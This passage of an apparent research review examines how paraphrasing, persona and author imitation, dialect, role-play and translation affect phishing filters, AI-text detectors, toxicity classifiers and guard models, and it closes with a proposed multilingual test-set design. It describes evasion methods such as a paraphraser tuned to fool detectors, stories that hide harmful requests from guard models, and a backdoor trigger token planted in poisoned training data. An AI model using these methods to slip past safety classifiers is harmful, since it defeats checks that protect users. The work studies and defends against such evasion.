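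The detectors' results differed significantly between the three procedures (q < 0.001, where q is a p-value adjusted for the number of tests). Since the source messages were the same each time, the difference must come from the rewriting. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for four detectors, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Synonym swaps | Free rewriting |
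|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Free rewriting lowered scores most for the three detectors that had handled synonyms best. ScamLLM's collapse is less alarming because its developers built it to screen requests to language models, not emails. SpamAssassin, a long-established spam filter, did better on the freely rewritten messages, so a rewrite that gets past one filter can make a message easier for another to catch. The coefficient also counts errors on legitimate emails, so these scores don't directly show how many phishing messages got through.

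None of the three procedures gave the messages a new persona, so the experiment shows how much rewording can do by itself.

Chen and colleagues also compared the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed with those they caught. Words expressing urgency were about 15 percentage points less common in the missed messages. References to logins or accounts were 36 to 38 points less common, and requests to submit information were 32 to 39 points less common. The messages SecureNet missed scored higher on a measure of persuasion through scarcity, meaning an appeal to limited time or supply. The missed messages apparently still pressured the reader, but without the usual words.

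A separate comparison tested whether a conversational tone might explain why PhishingV3 missed some phishing messages written by five language models. It compared the messages that both PhishingV3 and SecureNet caught with those that only SecureNet caught. Urgency was 23 to 41 points less common in the messages PhishingV3 missed, while conversational wording differed by less than 4 points and never significantly. This suggests that missing keywords matter more than a conversational tone, at least for this detector.

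The evidence is correlational, and the researchers identified features such as "conversational wording" from recurring words and phrases, which is a crude way to measure a voice. Some of the rewritten messages also lacked requests, so they may no longer have been phishing.

A language model's default writing style can also affect whether its phishing is detected. When Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing, detection rates changed for every detector they evaluated. The SecureNet detector caught 7.4% of the messages written by DeepSeek's model, while the XGBoost detector caught 87.8%. Direct instructions to visit a link or page appeared in 37.1% of the messages from a GPT model and 83.6% of those from Gemini. A filter tested on phishing from one language model may therefore do much better or worse on phishing from another,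 even if the attacker hasn't asked for a particular style.

### Rewriting in a named author's voice

In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) directly tested persona rewriting on an AI-text detector. They took 991 AI-written answers to everyday questions on topics such as cooking and budgeting. They asked Gemini to rewrite each answer in the style of one of 55 named writers, giving it a sample of that writer's work. After rewriting, the median score from QuillBot's commercial detector fell from 100% to 0%, and the mean fell from 67.9% to 11.2%.

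The detector missed some machine text even before rewriting, scoring 269 of the original answers below 20%, so the fairest test uses the 699 that started at 50% or higher. Only 67 of these still scored at least 50% after rewriting, an evasion rate of about 90%.

This figure can't be attributed to an author's voice, because the study had no neutral rewrite for comparison. Gemini might have lowered the scores as much by rewording the texts in an ordinary style. Ameen and colleagues also didn't check whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, and there is good reason to doubt that all of them did. The median length rose from 92 words to 428, usually because a short answer had become an essay, so most of the text the detector scored was typically new.

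Longer rewrites didn't score lower than shorter ones, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length. Three-quarters of the rewrites were at least 2.9 times as long as their originals, so the study has little evidence on rewrites that stay the same length.

Copying accounts for part of the drop. Some rewrites contained phrases copied from the human writer's sample. The mean score was 1.5% for rewrites with more than 20% of their five-word sequences from the sample, but it was still only 15.2% for those with less than 5%, so copying can't be the main explanation.

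The differences between the imitated writers are better evidence that voice matters. Every rewrite imitating ten of them, including Haruki Murakami and George Monbiot, scored 0%. The mean stayed above 50% for six others and was highest for Maria Popova, at 73.8%. Gemini rewrote all of these texts, so rewriting alone can't explain the gap. Ameen and colleagues point out that the writers whose imitations were still detected mostly explain ideas, science or policy, whereas those at 0% more often write personal or anecdotal prose. They suggest that the detector may treat measured exposition as machine-like regardless of who wrote it.

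That would be a style shortcut, but they haven't tested it. The original answers, the writing samples and sometimes the instructions also varied between authors, and some authors had as few as five texts. A simple first test would be to run the detector on the authors' own writing. If Popova's own essays also scored high, the detector would be mistaking a human style for a machine one.

### Why a detector based on style can still work

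Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) found in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that style can still be a good basis for a detector, even when imitating an author defeats a commercial one. Their main detector, StyleDetect, uses a neural network trained to tell whether two texts have the same author. The network learns to give similar vectors to texts by one person on different topics, so the vectors reflect writing habits more than subject matter. StyleDetect then compares a new text with 100 examples of known machine writing.

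They tested it on Reddit comments written by language models and then altered in several ways. The table gives some of its AUC scores and those of two statistical detectors.

| Machine text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini in a given author's style | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
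| Rewritten by TinyStyler, a model trained to imitate style | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

StyleDetect's AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.99 against all the existing attacks in the comparison. TinyStyler lowered it the most but made the text much easier for the statistical detectors to recognise. The 100 examples gave StyleDetect information that the statistical detectors lacked, so Rivera Soto and colleagues also built a detector that used the same examples but compared meaning instead of style. Its AUC on unaltered text was only 0.73, which suggests the style vectors made most of the difference.

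The researchers then built a stronger attack. They trained a paraphraser to imitate a particular person from a few samples of their writing, and tuned it to produce text that a detector would classify as human-written. On single documents it evaded every detector they tried, including the style-based ones. Detection recovered when the detectors averaged their scores over several texts from the same source. Five blog posts were enough, but on Reddit the attack kept working until the detectors had about 50 comments. Style is therefore a robust signal against the earlier attacks but not against every imitation.

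This fits with the QuillBot result if "style" is separated into broad and fine features. Asking Gemini to write like Murakami changes broad features, such as the use of anecdotes and the first person, but may leave finer patterns in its writing unchanged. Rivera Soto and colleagues say their vectors capture features finer than "formal" or "casual". A detector that relies on broad features could therefore fail on rewritten text that a detector using fine ones still recognises.

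The detectors also had different tasks. StyleDetect had examples of machine writing to compare with, while nobody outside QuillBot knows exactly what its detector relies on. Ameen and colleagues scored no human text, so their results can't be used to calculate an AUC. Neither team ran the other's detector, so the explanation remains untested.

The study by Rivera Soto and colleagues also includes something close to the neutral control that the QuillBot study lacked. GPT-4o-mini's plain paraphrases lowered the AUC of both statistical detectors more than its imitations of authors did, so imitation seems to have added nothing to the attack in that experiment. The result may not carry over to Gemini and QuillBot, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole fall from 100% to 0% to the imitation of famous authors.

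### When an ordinary voice looks harmful

A classifier that relies on style as a shortcut can also flag people who aren't trying to deceive it. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.279, almost twice the 0.148 average for the Standard American English tweets. Their average on the classifier's separate identity hate score was nearly nine times as high.

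Ghimire's comparison shows that the classifier treats the two collections of tweets differently, but not how much of this comes from dialect. The tweets also differed in topic, and another model had assigned the dialect labels. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, though some probably weren't. The median toxicity score for the African American English tweets was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced much of the difference in the averages.

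Paired texts give a cleaner test. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite requests for AI-generated images in five dialects of English, then tested text filters meant to block harmful requests. One of them, NSFW-T, is built on DistilBERT, like the stronger of Liu and Stirewalt's phishing filters. Its false-positive rate on harmless requests rose from 15.6% in standard English to 32.4% in African American English. Its detection rate on harmful requests rose by nearly the same amount, from 71.6% to 88.1%. The filter flagged more of everything rather than getting better at recognising harm, which is what would happen if dialect simply added a fixed amount to $z$.

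A change of dialect could cause more false positives or more missed harmful requests, depending on the dialect and the filter. NSFW-T's false-positive rate reached 43.8% in Chicano English, hardly changed in Indian English, and fell in Jamaican English. The share of harmful requests that OpenAI's moderation service detected fell from 30.0% to 26.9% in African American English and to 25.4% in Jamaican English.

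Unfamiliar spelling alone isn't enough to explain these results. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the standard requests until a language model's vectors had shifted as far as they did for the dialect versions. In the most extreme case, dialect raised the flagging rate by 28 points more than typos did.

The researchers also translated the dialect versions back into standard English and found that the meaning had hardly changed, but this doesn't show that a native speaker would have written them that way. One published example turns "the window" into "da window" and drops the final g from several words, so these versions may exaggerate the dialect and perhaps the size of the error.

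Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training data. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When annotators were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive. A classifier that reproduces the original labels perfectly will also reproduce this bias.

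HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, includes reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. Four classifiers, two of them commercial, got only about 18% to 40% of these sentences right but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because classifiers see plenty of harmless swearing in training but very few reclaimed slurs. If they are right, the classifiers have learned which rude words are usually harmless, but not how to tell how a speaker is using them.

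Newer systems still have trouble with such look-alikes. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages on harmful messages and harmless ones that resemble them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two kinds less well than a native speaker did. The researchers, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, interpret the results as support for judging a message by what it does. The most natural explanation for the errors is that the systems relied on surface wording, since the messages were chosen to have similar wording, but scoring below a native speaker doesn't prove this.

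### How little is known about role-play

Very few studies directly test guard models or toxicity classifiers on role-played text. Most research on role-play measures whether a chatbot complies with a request, which depends on the chatbot's training as well as any classifier around it.

*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model of the same name, offers the closest evidence on missed harm. Its error analysis includes harmful prompts that the model passed, several of which hide the request in an elaborate story or a role-play persona. These examples show that the failure happens, but not how often. Telling whether fiction made the requests harder to detect would require the number of role-played prompts the model caught and its results on the same requests without the story. A substantial share of the apparent misses also had debatable labels, which is likely to be a bigger problem for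 fiction, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a passage is harmful.

The closest evidence on false alarms is *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), an audit of OpenAI's moderation system using material from well-known television shows. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that the system flagged a substantial portion of the synopses, and some genres more than others. According to Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024), it even flagged some scripts rated PG, a rating for material that may be unsuitable for some children.

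The audit shows that fiction doesn't reliably protect a text from being flagged, but it can't isolate the effect of the fictional frame. A crime drama contains violence, and the system might have flagged the same events just as often in a news report. The frame might have lowered the scores while the violence raised them by more. OpenAI has also changed its moderation system since the audit, so the results are weak evidence of current error rates.

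In a more controlled experiment, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) left the harmful content unchanged and varied only the text around it. One addition, a claim about context, flipped 12.3% of the guard model Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on harmful replies, while additions that affected only the tone flipped 1.7% on average. No addition flipped more than 1.2% of a second guard model's verdicts. The experiment did not test additions that turned the reply into a story or a character's speech, so the size of the effect for role-play remains unknown.

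## Whether text that fools a classifier in one language fools it in another

Suppose a scammer rewords an English phishing email until an English-trained filter passes it, then translates the new version into Spanish. The filter may pass the Spanish email too, or it may catch it because the wording that got the English version through has disappeared in translation. Researchers use the word "transfer" for several different things, so many studies that seem to settle this question answer a different one.

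### Three meanings of transfer

Cross-lingual transfer is a classifier's ability to apply what it learned in one language to another, as when a filter trained on English emails recognises phishing in Spanish. Method transfer means that an attacker's procedure works in more than one language. Swapping words for synonyms might work as well on Spanish emails as on English ones, but the attacker would have to find new swaps for each Spanish email. Survival after translation means that a particular rewrite that fooled the classifier in English still fools it after being translated.

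A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on another. Synonym swaps might fool a filter in both English and Spanish, even if it usually classifies Spanish accurately. The same filter might still catch every successful English rewrite once it is translated, because each one depended on how the filter handled a particular English word. A filter that cannot classify Spanish might pass every Spanish email, including translations of both the rewrites and the originals, so the rewriting would have made no difference.

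"Transfer" can also mean that a text written to fool one model fools a different one. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied this in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) calls it "cross-lingual" when the two models are translation systems with different output languages. Neither study tests one classifier on the same message in two languages.

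### One attack method in five languages

In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, an early study of method transfer, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) attacked two sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. Both were built on a multilingual version of DistilBERT. One was trained on Amazon reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and the other on tweets in those four languages and Arabic. Unlike an English-trained classifier, both therefore had labelled training examples in every language attacked.

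The researchers first trained mT5, a language model pretrained on more than a hundred languages, to paraphrase. They then connected it to the classifier and trained it further to write paraphrases that lowered the classifier's confidence in the right label. This second step needs the classifier's weights, which a scammer facing a mail provider's filter doesn't have. Two other models penalised paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning or switched to another language. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier changed its label and the paraphrase met minimum scores for similarity, fluency and staying in the same language.

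For comparison, Roth and colleagues adapted two English attacks, CLARE and BAE, to several languages. These attacks change a text one token at a time and query the classifier to see whether each change helps. The paraphraser, which tried 32 candidates per text, succeeded far more often than either baseline did with a similar number of queries. In many cases at least one baseline overtook it, but only after 512, 1,024 or more queries. The comparison slightly favors the paraphraser, because the query count excludes what it learned from the classifier during training.

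Success was fairly consistent across the four European languages, but all three attacks were less successful in Arabic. The attackers' tools were also weaker in Arabic, so this result doesn't show that the classifier was more robust there. The paraphrase collection had about 6,500 usable Arabic sentences and 158,000 English ones, and the model that suggested replacement words for the baselines was also trained on less Arabic. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla classifiers, notes that attacks designed for English rely on synonym databases and paraphrase collections that most languages lack. An attack may therefore fail in a low-resource language only because the tools for it haven't been built yet.

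The check that rewrites preserved meaning was also weak. In one published example, a baseline turned "I love that it keeps the wine cold" into "I doubt that it keeps the wine cold", and the pair scored 0.92 for similarity, above the minimum of 0.6. The paraphraser turned a French complaint that a new battery was barely better than the old one into praise for a much better battery. The classifier's new label was correct both times, so the success rates include some attacks that should have counted as failures.

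Roth and colleagues ran each attack within one language. They didn't translate a successful German rewrite into French and run the classifier again, so their study gives evidence about whether the attack method works across languages, but not about whether a rewrite that fools the classifier still fools it after translation.

### Attacks that mix languages

When Roth and colleagues trained the paraphraser without the language check, it often put foreign words into its output. Tan and Joty had already used such code-switching as an attack in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (2021). They tested English-trained classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their stronger attack replaced phrases in the English sentences with translations into other languages and searched for the mixture that misled the classifier most. The table gives accuracy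 for two multilingual encoders.

| Test sentences | XLM-RoBERTa (large) | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 79.9% | 65.7% |
| Mixed at random | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Mixed to mislead the classifier | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Random mixing lowered scores by 5 to 6 points, so the search caused nearly all the damage. The true drop from random mixing is probably somewhat larger, because the unmixed scores are averages over fifteen languages, while the mixed sentences all started as English, usually the easiest language for these models. Tan and Joty present the attack as a worst case. It could combine several languages and scripts in one sentence, whereas people who mix languages normally use two.

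They also tested a simpler version of the attack, which replaced single words using bilingual dictionaries. It cut the accuracy of the larger XLM-RoBERTa from 81.1% to 6.1% when any dictionary translation was allowed, but only to 28.3% when the replacement also had to appear in a translation of the whole sentence. Many of the extra successes without this check on meaning may have used the wrong sense of a word.

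Roth and colleagues also cite a 2021 attack by Das and colleagues, who put similar-sounding replacements into text that mixed English with Bengali or Hindi. These attacks search for a mixture that fools the classifier, so they don't test whether an existing English rewrite would still work in another language.

### A gap between languages as an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model get it wrong. Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, argued that a failure of cross-lingual transfer has the same form. Let $E_{\text{en}}$ be the vectors that an encoder gives the words of an English sentence, $E_{\text{fr}}$ the vectors for its French translation, and $\delta = E_{\text{fr}} - E_{\text{en}}$ the gap between them. If $f$ is the classifier, transfer fails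 when

$$f(E_{\text{fr}}) = f(E_{\text{en}} + \delta) \neq f(E_{\text{en}}), \qquad \text{with } \lVert \delta_i \rVert \text{ small for every word } i$$

This would be the usual definition of an adversarial example if an attacker had chosen $\delta$. Most work on alignment tries to shrink $\delta$, but Huang and colleagues trained the classifier to tolerate it, using methods developed to defend against attackers.

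One of these methods is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the smallest loss $L$, a measure of how wrong its answers are on the labelled examples. Adversarial training adds the most harmful perturbation allowed to each example and minimises the loss there:

$$\min_f \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(\text{Enc}(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

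Here $x$ is a training text, $y$ its label, $\text{Enc}(x)$ its vectors and $\varepsilon$ the largest perturbation allowed for each word. Randomised smoothing is a gentler method that adds random noise instead of the worst possible noise. One variant replaces English words with English synonyms. None of these methods requires text in the target language.

Huang and colleagues trained mBERT only on English and tested it on PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and XNLI, the dataset that Tan and Joty attacked. The table gives average accuracy over all test languages, including English.

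| Training | PAWS-X (7 languages) | XNLI (15 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4% | 66.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Random noise | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| Synonyms | 85.4% | 67.6% |

The results are averages over ten runs, which makes the small gains more believable. Synonym training helped most in languages unlike English, raising PAWS-X accuracy by about four points in both Japanese and Korean. On XNLI, it lowered English accuracy by 1.3 points.

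In an earlier study, *Leveraging Adversarial Training in Self-Learning for Cross-Lingual Text Classification*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about noise. They trained mBERT to sort English news into four topics. Adding worst-case noise during training raised accuracy on Chinese news from 71.3% to 82.0%, while random noise raised it to only 73.8%. Average accuracy across their seven non-English languages was 74.2% with ordinary training, 73.5% with random noise and 79.5% with worst-case noise.

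Dong and colleagues chose their training settings using labelled examples from each target language, whereas Huang and colleagues used only English ones. A developer without labelled Chinese text might therefore not get the eleven-point gain. The two studies also used different tasks, so it is hard to say which kind of noise is better in general. Training on worst-case noise also helped with code-switching. When Dong and colleagues replaced about a third of the words in English news with Chinese ones, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.5% for the ordinary classifier and from 94.4% to 91.3% for the one trained on worst-case noise.

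The analogy with an attack is limited because an attacker chooses a perturbation to beat a particular classifier, while nobody designed the gap between English and French. Huang and colleagues think this is why random noise worked better for them, though Dong and colleagues' results count against that explanation. The formula also subtracts vectors word by word, as if both sentences had the same number of words in the same order. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of word order and tried training on sentences with neighbouring words swapped, but average accuracy on PAWS-X rose only from 83.4% to 83.5%.

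If an encoder represents a language badly, its vectors for that language can lie well outside the region where the classifier has learned to tolerate noise. Training with random noise lowered XNLI accuracy from 50.0% to 48.4% in Swahili and from 53.0% to 50.5% in Thai.

Even where the analogy holds, it explains only why a classifier might judge an ordinary message differently in French. Whether a successful English attack also works in French depends on how translation changes the attack.

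### How to measure survival after translation

In the earlier example, translating a phishing email into Spanish lowers its $z$ from 2 to 0.5, still above the cut-off of 0. Suppose a rewrite lowers the English email's $z$ by 2.5, to −0.5, so that it gets through, and that translation lowers $z$ by a further 1.5 whatever the wording.

If the rewrite worked by toning down the urgency, its Spanish translation will be less urgent too. The translated original scores 0.5 and the filter catches it, while the translated rewrite scores −2 and gets through. But if the rewrite worked by replacing a common English word with a rare synonym, the translator may use the same Spanish word for both. Both translations then score 0.5, and the filter catches them. If translation lowered $z$ by 3 instead of 1.5, both translations would get through in either case, and the scammer would not need to rewrite the message.

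A test of survival therefore has to include the untouched originals. The tester collects 100 English emails that the filter flags but whose rewrites it passes, and puts both versions through the same translator, after checking that its translations are good enough. Suppose the filter misses 40 of the 100 translated rewrites and 25 of the 100 translated originals. The part attributable to the attack is

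$$40\% - 25\% = 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

Reporting only the 40% would make the attack seem to transfer between languages far better than it does. Reporting both figures also helps in choosing a fix, because the 25% comes from the filter's weakness in the new language, and training it to resist English rewrites may do little about that.

The originals must be the same 100 emails, not a fresh sample of phishing, because emails that are easy to disguise tend to be borderline ones that translation also pushes below the threshold. If the filter missed only 10% of translated phishing in general, using that figure as the control would put the attack's effect at 30 percentage points instead of 15.

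The 15 points are also a net figure. For example, the filter might miss only the rewrite for 20 emails, only the original for 5, both for 20 and neither for 55. The margin of error would then be about nine points either way, so 100 pairs are enough to detect an effect but not to measure it precisely.

### The nearest published tests

None of the studies below makes this comparison for a classifier of harmful text, but several come close enough to be useful.

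Some attacks work across languages because the part that fools the classifier is never translated. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, tampered with 3.3% of the training data for toxicity classifiers so that the meaningless token "cf" would make a neutral text look toxic. They planted the token in one language and tested six. The average success rates they report, which include tests in the language where they planted the token, are 71.6% for a classifier built on Google's Gemma, 18.4% for one built on Llama 3.1 and 13.5% for one built on Aya. Without those tests, their results table gives averages of about 66%, 11% and 1%, so the token hardly worked in other languages for Aya. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that images altered to disrupt captions in one language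 also led to badly wrong captions in English. A phishing email has no such fixed part unless the attack relies on something like a link or a brand name.

In *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) wrote false statements in English, translated them into six languages and inserted them into passages that an English-trained mBERT system had to answer questions about. Without false statements, the system's average score was 52.1 out of 100. The most damaging kind of statement lowered the score to 17.2 when it was written in English, 23.2 in German and 29.5 in Chinese. The score fell furthest, to 7.5, when the statement was in the same language as the question.

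Misleading text can keep much of its effect when translated, at least when it works by resembling an answer. But Rosenthal and colleagues didn't select statements that had already fooled the system in English, so their averages don't show whether the same statements succeeded in each language. Question answering also differs from classification because the system has to pick an answer from the passage, and a false statement gives it another option.

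A more recent study, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It used language models to edit English texts to change mBERT's classification, then translated the edited texts into Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. On XNLI, the edits by Google's Gemma 3 changed the classification for 43.4% of texts in English and for 42.4% to 43.0% in the other languages. These rates cover all the edits, not just those that worked in English, so the edits that worked in Swahili could be the same ones or mostly different ones.

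High enough rates rule out the second possibility. On a task of sorting sentences by topic, edits by the language model Qwen2.5 changed the classifier's label for 92.2% of texts in English and 92.7% in Swahili, so at least 92% of the edits that worked in English must also have worked in Swahili. However, the edits were meant to change the topic, for example from politics to science, so a good classifier should have changed its label in both languages. The overlap is therefore better evidence of cross-lingual transfer than of an attack that survives the change of language, because an attack has to keep the meaning the same.

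Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, ran six published attacks on an English sentiment classifier built on BERT, then translated each text that fooled it into Spanish, German and French, and back into English from each. On average, more than 66% of the texts stopped fooling the classifier after at least one of the three round trips. For TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for close synonyms, about half the texts still fooled the classifier after a round trip through any one language.

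Because the texts were translated back into English, this experiment measures what translation does to an attack's wording, not how a classifier handles Spanish. It also has no control with unaltered originals. The attacks mostly changed individual words or letters, and a translator can easily replace an odd word with a normal one. Translation should be less likely to undo a change of tone or the removal of urgent language. Language models' rewrites may therefore still fool a classifier after translation more often than Bhandari and Chen's texts did, though their experiment doesn't test this.

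An attacker can also select texts that survive translation. Bhandari and Chen changed the search to keep only texts that still fooled the classifier after being translated into chosen languages and back. The modified search succeeded on 60% to 75% as many texts as the original attacks. When they ran the TextFooler version with two languages and tested the results on a third, 67% to 74% survived, compared with 51% to 52% for ordinary TextFooler. Survival rates measured on ordinary attacks can therefore be too low for an attacker who checks translations during the search, so testing the worst case requires running that kind of search too.

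## Building a test set that separates language from voice

A phishing filter that misses a chatty email in Spanish may handle Spanish badly, or it may give lower scores to chatty emails in any language. It may also handle each separately but fail on the combination. Most of the studies described so far varied only the language or only the voice, so their results can't separate these explanations. A test set can separate them if each message appears in at least two voices in each language, and if people check that the rewriting hasn't changed the message's purpose.

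### Six versions of each message

A language model makes a neutral rewrite and a persona rewrite of each original message. The original and both rewrites appear in English and in the target language, which makes six versions. Every harmful message also needs a harmless partner on the same subject. For a text demanding a fake delivery fee, the partner could be a real courier's notice about a parcel. The partner goes through the same rewriting and translation, so each pair of messages produces twelve texts.

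Suppose a filter has these detection rates on the harmful half of such a test (the numbers are invented):

| Language | Original | Neutral rewrite | Persona rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 92% | 88% |
| Other language | 90% | 84% | 70% |

Part of the drop from the original to the persona rewrite comes from rewording alone, which is why the study of imitated authors, with no neutral rewrites, couldn't isolate the effect of voice. If $D$ is the detection rate, the effect of the persona beyond paraphrase is

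$$P = D_{\text{neutral}} - D_{\text{persona}}$$

The persona's effect is a drop of $92 - 88 = 4$ points in English and $84 - 70 = 14$ points in the other language. The drop is 10 points larger in the other language, a difference statisticians call the interaction.

Testing language and voice separately would miss their combined effect. Translating the originals lowers detection by 7 points, and the persona rewrite lowers it by 9 points in English. Adding the two losses predicts a detection rate of 81% for the combination, but the actual rate is 70%. Averaging the persona effect over both languages gives 14.5 points, which overstates the 9-point loss in English and understates the 20-point loss in translation.

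The interaction counts extra missed messages, so it can be above zero even when the persona lowers the filter's scores equally in both languages. At 84% detection, more messages score just above the threshold than at 92%, so the same drop in scores pushes more of them below it. If the scores follow bell curves of the same width, the drop that takes English from 92% to 88% would take the other language from 84% to about 78%, which accounts for roughly 2 of the interaction's 10 points. Testers should therefore save the scores as well as the verdicts.

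The harmless versions help show what kind of failure this is. If the filter flags 6% of the harmless neutral rewrites in the other language but only 1% of the harmless persona rewrites, the persona has probably lowered all the scores, and a lower threshold may recover much of the loss. If it flags 6% of both, the filter has become worse at telling phishing from ordinary mail in that voice, and a lower threshold would catch more phishing only by raising more false alarms.

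*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published model for this design, though it crosses language with setting instead of voice. It puts 670 harmful requests into four versions, in English or Korean and with American or Korean institutions and places. Each request has a harmless counterpart with similar keywords. The study tested the answers of language models, not classifiers. Many of the requests used tactics such as role-play, and the Korean versions generally drew less harmful answers than the English ones. When the researchers removed the tactics and left a direct request, the Korean versions drew more harmful answers from open-source models. Without the direct versions, the test would have given the wrong direction for the language effect on ordinary requests to those models.

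### Why the messages have to match

Comparing groups of texts can give badly misleading results when the groups contain different items. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used HateCheck, the set of test sentences that includes reclaimed slurs, to measure this problem. They asked four language models to label its English sentences as hateful or not. All four had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95.

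Part of GLM-5.3-Flash's apparent bias in false positives seems to come from the makeup of the test set. The model flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but 8 of the 13 false positives were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only the 421 sentence templates worded identically for all seven groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points over the average of the other groups, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8 points.

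Matching didn't remove the gaps in how often the models missed hate. Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. One of them passed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence when it named trans people instead. The overall error rates didn't predict which gaps would remain after matching and which would mostly disappear.

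Messages in two languages can't match as closely as Wang and Song's sentences did, but their content should still match. If the persona rewrites came mostly from investment scams and the neutral ones mostly from parcel scams, the measured effect of the persona would partly be an effect of the topic. When one version of a message fails a check, the tester should drop all six versions and report how many messages this removed, because the remaining messages may be simpler than normal traffic.

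### Choosing the languages

The test languages should come from the traffic the classifier will face, not from the list its developer says it supports. Counting the languages in recent messages is a good start, but the count can miss some. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a system that rewrites chat messages in the voices of invented people. Its language count combines Malay with Indonesian because the software used couldn't tell the two apart. Messages in an unexpected script, such as Ukrainian typed in Latin letters, can also be counted under the wrong language.

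User complaints are a better guide to where the harm is than counts of flagged messages, because a filter that misses most of the phishing in a language will make phishing in that language look rare. Every test should also include English text from the same source for comparison.

Each extra language improves coverage but needs its own translators and reviewers. A few languages with good native reviewers are more useful than many with unchecked translations. If the traffic allows, one of them should use a different script from English and one should be a low-resource language, since earlier evidence suggests transfer is least predictable in these cases.

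The tester also has to choose a country, because a message may break the rules in one country and not in another, even if they share a language. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, takes its definitions of harm from 17 regional sources of AI regulation and treats French and Canadian French as separate settings.

### Translated, adapted or native messages

| Source of the messages | What it gains | What it costs |
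|---|---|---|
| Translation | Close matches between the languages | Foreign scenarios and traces of translation |
| Cultural adaptation | Believable scenarios with the same purpose | Names and institutions change along with the language |
| Native writing | Local wording and local kinds of harm | No English counterpart to compare with |

Test sets in other languages are usually translated from English. A review of 37 benchmarks, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, repeatedly found reliance on translated English prompts and limited use of local categories of harm. *All Languages Matter* (2023) ran its English texts through Google Translate, paid professional translators 3,000 dollars for two rounds of proofreading, and then inspected a random tenth of the data, of which more than 99% passed. It still warns that the translated sentences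 may not represent harm in the cultures concerned.

Proofreading can't fix that, because the translation may be accurate. A fake American tax refund in flawless Korean is a scam that few Koreans would receive. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) argues more generally that translated benchmarks inherit the structure of harm in their English source. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, also cites work by Shukla and colleagues in which composite harms, those made up of several elements, often changed meaning in translation.

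Translated text also tends to keep traces of its source, known as translationese, such as literal idioms, English word order or a level of politeness that no bank would use. These traces could make a test too easy if an English-trained encoder handles English-like wording better, or too hard if odd phrasing confuses it. Some of them are realistic in phishing, since scammers do translate their messages with AI, but genuine mail from a local bank has none. If a test compares translated phishing with native bank mail, the classifier can score well by detecting translation instead of fraud. The Japanese phishing collection described earlier seems to have a similar flaw. The phishing and the genuine mail should therefore go through the same process.

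If every message starts in English, only the versions in the target language are translations. The tester can separate the effect of language from that of translation by writing half of the messages in the target language and translating those into English. If the gap in the classifier's results between the languages is much larger in one half than in the other, translation is probably part of the cause.

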